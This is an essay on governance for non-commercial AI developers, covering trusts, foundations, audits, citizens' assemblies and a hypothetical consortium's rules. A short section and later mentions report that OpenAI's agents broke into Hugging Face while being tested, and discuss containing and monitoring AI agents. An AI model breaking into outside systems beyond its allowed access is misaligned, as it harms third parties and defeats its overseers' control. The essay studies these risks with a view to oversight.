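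Sharing model weights with selected outsiders has led to leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

Supervised study looks more promising for a sponsor that wants both scrutiny and protection. A university could invite critics to a secure room, let them run any test they liked, and check their results only for dangerous details before publication. Because the sponsor would still choose the critics, an outside body should be able to send its own. A sponsor content to stay behind the frontier could instead delay releasing its model until similar open-weight models were available, when the release would add little danger.

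A sponsor that plans to publish its model's weights still needs security before it publishes them. An attacker who secretly altered the model during training could spread the change to everyone who downloaded it, and the sponsor's own tests might show that it should not publish the weights at all.

### When the model is the intruder

RAND's levels mainly address people breaking in, but a developer also has to keep its own AI systems from escaping containment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were being tested. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*).

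OpenAI has far more money and staff than most non-commercial sponsors could hope for. Suppose a charity tests 1,000 agents at once. If each agent takes one action every ten seconds, together they would take 8.6 million actions a day. Ten people who each checked one action every ten seconds for eight hours would see about one in 300. The charity would have to rely on other AI systems to flag suspicious actions, and would need people who could tell when those systems had missed something.

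A small sponsor should therefore run experiments no larger than its staff can monitor. It could test 20 agents instead of 1,000, keep them off the internet, and stop the test when the staff go home. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes letting technical staff trigger an emergency pause themselves. The proposal was meant for a government project, but it would be especially useful to a charity, where the only person watching at night may be a junior engineer.

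## Proposed governance arrangements and how they would work together

Letting engineers pause an experiment addresses only one weakness of a non-commercial sponsor. Researchers and lawyers have proposed arrangements to address the others, and organisations outside AI have already tried several.

| Weakness | Proposed arrangement | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors press for revenue | A veto share | A separate body holds one share that earns nothing but can block a release | The holder gives way when the company needs money |
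| Managers capture the sponsor's board | Directors barred from company boards | Nobody who oversees the company also helps to run it | Overseers know only what managers tell them |
| Nobody can enforce the purpose | A purpose that needs outside consent to amend | A regulator must approve any change | Directors reinterpret the old wording |
| Doctrine shapes the model | Citizens' assemblies on model behaviour | People chosen by lot recommend principles | The sponsor picks the questions or ignores the answers |
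| Security is weak | Independent audits | Outside testers attack the system and report what they find | The testers want the sponsor to hire them again |
| Outsiders never consented | A handover to a public body | The sponsor gives up authority above a set level of capability | No suitable body exists |

### Locks on the purpose and on releases

In England, a charitable company cannot change its purposes without the Charity Commission's consent. This requirement is stronger than OpenAI's promise to give the attorneys general notice, because the change cannot go ahead if the regulator does nothing. But it also makes a badly worded purpose harder to correct. A charity whose purpose was "to publish language models" might have to seek permission before withholding a dangerous one, so the original wording should include a power not to publish.

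When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a veto share, called a founders' share, to an independent company whose trustees could outvote all other shareholders to protect Reuters's independence. Nobody was supposed to own 15% or more of Reuters. In 2007 the Thomson family's holding company wanted 53% of a merged group that would include Reuters, and the trustees waived the limit. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to continue on its own. He may have been right, but any AI developer with a large computing bill could make the same argument.

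The veto would need to cover large training runs and internal use as well as releases, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### Danish foundations that own companies

Foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Economists call these owners industrial foundations. Typically, a founder permanently gives the foundation a controlling stake, and the dividends fund the foundation. The company can also have outside investors, provided the foundation keeps enough votes for control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but has about 77% of the votes.

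Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as others. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Neither study proves that foundation ownership caused these results, because founders may have given foundations companies that were already sound.

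*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that they tended to perform better when their foundations were more separate from them, for example by sharing fewer directors. This supports barring directors from sitting on both boards, although the study measured financial performance, not loyalty to a charitable purpose.

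In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk's board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors. The chairman and six other directors agreed to leave, and Lars Rebien Sørensen became the company's chairman while still chairing the foundation. The foundation thus changed most of the board, whereas OpenAI's directors could not sustain a single dismissal for a week. However, the foundation was unhappy with the company's commercial performance, so we still don't know whether it would use its votes in a way that reduced profit.

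An AI laboratory would find it hard to adopt the Danish model when it is founded, because Danish founders usually gave away companies that already made money, while a new laboratory needs billions before it earns anything.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, holds one special share with no right to profits and no expiry date. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

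The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the five seats were occupied in late October (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

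The Trust has to work through the directors it chooses. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Before the share sale, Anthropic had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors could object.

Those directors were not always a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. The seat's previous holder had resigned in May, so the Trust had gone months without fully using its main power.

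The Trust's independence also depends on where trustees work after they leave. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. Barring trustees from working there for two years after they leave the Trust would help.

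Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a different special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They use it to elect the directors the Trust does not choose. It lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, but the special share would let them keep control even if they gave away 98%. By contrast, a Danish founder who endows an industrial foundation gives up the votes along with the money.

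Lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, and that the majority required would rise as the technology became more powerful. They called the Trust a "modest experiment". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

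If he is right, the Trust is better protected against outside investors than against Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI's problem in November 2023 came only partly from investors, because nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive. A similar revolt at Anthropic could bring together the two groups that can defeat the Trust.

The Trust still has an advantage over OpenAI's Foundation, because none of its current trustees sits on the company's board. But OpenAI's safety committee can cite two delayed releases, and no comparable refusal by the Trust appears to be public. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

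Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a fund that could support charities or pay people directly, for example workers who lose their jobs to AI. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The company owns the fund outright, so the people it is meant to help have no right to the money and no vote on how to spend it.

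A university or foundation could use a trust like this to check a company without paying for computers. It should insist that it appoint some of the trustees, that the trust agreement be published, and that the trustees have their own technical staff.

### What 1,000 Americans wanted from a model

A citizens' assembly gathers people chosen by lot, gives them evidence and asks them for recommendations. Such assemblies can handle religious disputes. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended removing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

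Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something similar for AI in 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, used an online platform called Polis, where they could vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

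The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the ones with wide support in both main opinion groups, and rewrote them as principles for training. They then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two sets overlapped by about half, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human judges found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested, including disability and physical appearance. Public involvement did not make the model noticeably worse, at least at this size.

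Participants voted separately and never debated, so the exercise was not a full citizens' assembly. All of them were American, and Anthropic's researchers helped to decide which statements counted and how to phrase them. The most serious limitation for a religious sponsor is that the method favoured statements with broad agreement. It would drop a statement that half the public loved and half hated, and several faiths would most need help with statements like that.

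### Auditors the sponsor does not choose

An auditor who depends on a client for work has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from Enron for other services than for auditing.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories then polluted less.

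An AI sponsor could likewise pay into a fund and let an outside body choose its auditor. Checking the auditor's work would be harder than it is for pollution, where a second inspector can measure the smoke again, because competent, honest testers may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends an internal team that estimates the probability of catastrophe and is separate from the people responsible for reducing it, so that staff don't assess their own work.

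### Three designs for a larger project

A non-commercial body could also join a project that governments or investors pay for. The best-known models are CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva; the satellite consortium Intelsat; and Nick Bostrom's proposal for open shareholding.

| | CERN for AI | Intelsat-style project | Open shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per member state, if it copied CERN | By investment, with 52% for the United States | By shares, and some classes could have more votes |
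| Funding | Governments, in proportion to national income | Governments, plus companies that invest without votes | Investors worldwide |
| Security | CERN publishes its results, so an AI version would need new rules | Weights encrypted and divided among founding countries | The host government can demand staff vetting and other protection |
| Universities | Do much of the research | Contractors or testers | Shareholders or testers |
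| Foundations | Pay for research or equipment | Pay for independent checks | Shareholders |
| Churches | Advisers | Advisers | Shareholders |

Of the proposed models, CERN's offers universities the most. Governments control the laboratory, but teams from universities around the world build and run its large detectors and share the results. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its findings. A frontier AI laboratory could also rule out military work, but it could hardly publish every model's weights. It would also cost far more. CERN's budget is roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute every two weeks.

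In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill proposes a project founded by the United States and eight allies. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch.

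With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide most questions alone, because they would need only a simple majority. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The founders' agreement matters because the United States might come to hold two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies and individuals may buy some of the 23% of equity set aside for later investors, but only countries vote. If private investors bought all of it and the votes were recalculated without them, the American share would rise to about 68%.

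Forethought admits that its proposed list of founders is unjust to most of the world, and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Universities, foundations and churches would have no votes. The original Intelsat became a private company in 2001, so an international treaty does not guarantee that a project keeps its public character.

Bostrom gives non-commercial bodies a larger role, hoping that organisations with a remit to benefit humanity will own a significant portion of the AGI company. A single foreign country might own up to, say, 20%. Data centres in several countries would make it harder for the host government to seize the company.

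Anthropic's share sale is a partial test of this idea. Anyone with access to the American stock market can now invest in a frontier developer, but public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion before the sale. At that valuation, a foundation with $5 billion could have bought a third of one percent of Anthropic. It would share in the profits but could not outvote the founders, even if every other public shareholder voted with it.

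### A consortium with $5 billion

Suppose that 12 universities, five foundations and four religious bodies of different faiths pool $5 billion to spend over five years on building open scientific and educational models. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, so the consortium would be foolish to try to build frontier models.

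It budgets $2.25 billion for compute, $1.25 billion for staff and $500 million for security. Another $500 million goes into a fund for people its models harm, $250 million pays for audits and citizens' assemblies, and $250 million is an emergency reserve. Its compute budget of $450 million a year is about twice what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year.

The rules below are one possible combination of the arrangements above. The members create a charitable company in England and pay their contributions in advance.

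| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the board? | Four directors from the universities, two from the foundations, two from the faiths, four AI safety experts whom national science academies appoint, and three members of the public chosen by lot |
| Who cannot serve? | Anyone who works for a supplier, owns shares in one or sits on a company's board with a stake in the models |
| How does the board vote? | Eight of 15 votes for ordinary decisions; ten for a release, a much larger training run or a change in the model's principles |
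| What else does a release or larger run need? | The support of three of the four safety experts |
| Who can halt training? | The engineer on duty for 72 hours, or any two safety experts for 30 days |
| How strong is security? | SL3 from the first day, with no training of models that need more |
| What does the public see? | Accounts, votes with reasons, audit reports and test results without dangerous details; serious incidents within 15 days |
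| Who can enforce the rules? | The Charity Commission, plus two outside organisations with a contractual right to sue |
| When does authority pass to a public body? | When the auditor or two safety experts find that a model can substantially help an untrained person make a mass-casualty weapon, break into well-defended networks alone, or do most of the consortium's AI research unaided |

The safety experts' role follows Hastings-Woodhouse's recommendation for a board with binding authority and the technical knowledge to judge AI risks. In her plan, Congress would give the board its powers, but the consortium can write them into its own constitution. She also recommends a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case until it is resolved.

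Staff would report to the safety experts every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubled. OpenAI used the same doubling rule, the strictest that Hastings-Woodhouse found among the leading laboratories. A false alarm would be affordable, because leaving the computers idle for 72 hours would waste about $3.7 million of the $450 million annual cost.

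Seven people in at least four countries would hold parts of the key to the stored weights, and five of them would have to agree before anyone could move the weights. This arrangement adapts Forethought's idea of dividing weights among countries. It would not protect a model while it was running, so the consortium would still need its other SL3 defences.

People harmed by a model could claim from the fund without proving negligence, and an independent panel would decide their claims. The fund could pay 5,000 people $100,000 each. That might be enough if a tutoring system leaked pupils' records, but it would make almost no difference after a pandemic, so the handover must happen before a model becomes that dangerous.

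The consortium could reach the threshold sooner than its founders expect. A laboratory a year or two behind the frontier might soon have models as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. At the threshold, training would stop and the keyholders would lock the weights. A public body could take over only if it answered to elected legislatures in more than one country, as an Intelsat-style project might. If no such body existed after 90 days, the weights would stay locked, so that governments' failure to act would not give the consortium permission to continue.

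### A supplier demands an early release

In the consortium's second year, a cloud company provides 60% of its compute at half price. The company wants to present the new model at a conference in March, but the safety tests will not finish until June. It threatens to use its right to cancel the contract with 90 days' notice.

The supplier has no seat on the consortium's board, but this alone would not protect the consortium, because a supplier can apply pressure through its contract without having any votes. Amazon and Google, for example, hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic but supply much of what it needs to operate.

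Suppose the threat frightens all eight directors from the universities, foundations and faiths into favouring a March release of the model, and the three public members and two of the safety experts agree. Thirteen of the 15 directors would then be in favour, but the board still could not release the model, because a release needs the support of three safety experts.

If the company cancelled, the consortium would have to pay the full price of $540 million a year for the same compute, up from $270 million. The $250 million reserve would cover the difference for about 11 months, long enough to finish the tests and look for a cheaper supplier. If no other supplier had spare capacity, training would have to stop, but the consortium would not face investors demanding their money back.

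Its staff would be harder to keep. They have no shares to cash in, unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, but the cloud company could offer them jobs at several times their salaries. The safety experts could also be tempted, so their contracts forbid them to work for a supplier for two years after leaving. These rules would probably allow the consortium to survive one such dispute. If disputes happened every year, the reserve would soon run out.

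### The founders disagree about doctrine

A year later, two of the faiths want the model to discourage anyone who asks about assisted dying. Another faith wants it to discuss each person's circumstances, and the universities want it to explain the law and the main moral views without recommending any.

Changing the model's principles takes ten votes. The faiths have only two directors, so they could not impose their view even if they agreed with each other. The universities and foundations together have six, enough to block any change but not to pass one. The existing principles therefore stay in force unless the groups compromise, which gives great power to whoever wrote them. The founders should therefore ask a citizens' assembly to draft the principles before anyone trains a model, and the assembly should include people from countries where the consortium has no members.

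The assembly would have to debate assisted dying directly, even if its members disagreed, whereas the Polis method might discard the topic for lack of agreement. If the assembly decided that the AI should explain the main views, each faith could still publish its own clearly labelled version for people who wanted religious guidance. No version could hide what the law allows or withhold emergency help from a suicidal person. An outside auditor would check this by asking every version the same questions.

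One church might still refuse to support a common model that treats its teaching as one view among several. It could leave, but it would lose its vote in choosing the faiths' directors and could not take back the $400 million it had already paid. The other members could continue without it.

Separate versions would not help with a disagreement about the technology itself. Every version would use the same underlying model, so if one of the faiths came to believe that people should never build a machine that surpasses them intellectually, it would have to persuade the others to stop, or else leave a project that its own money was still funding.
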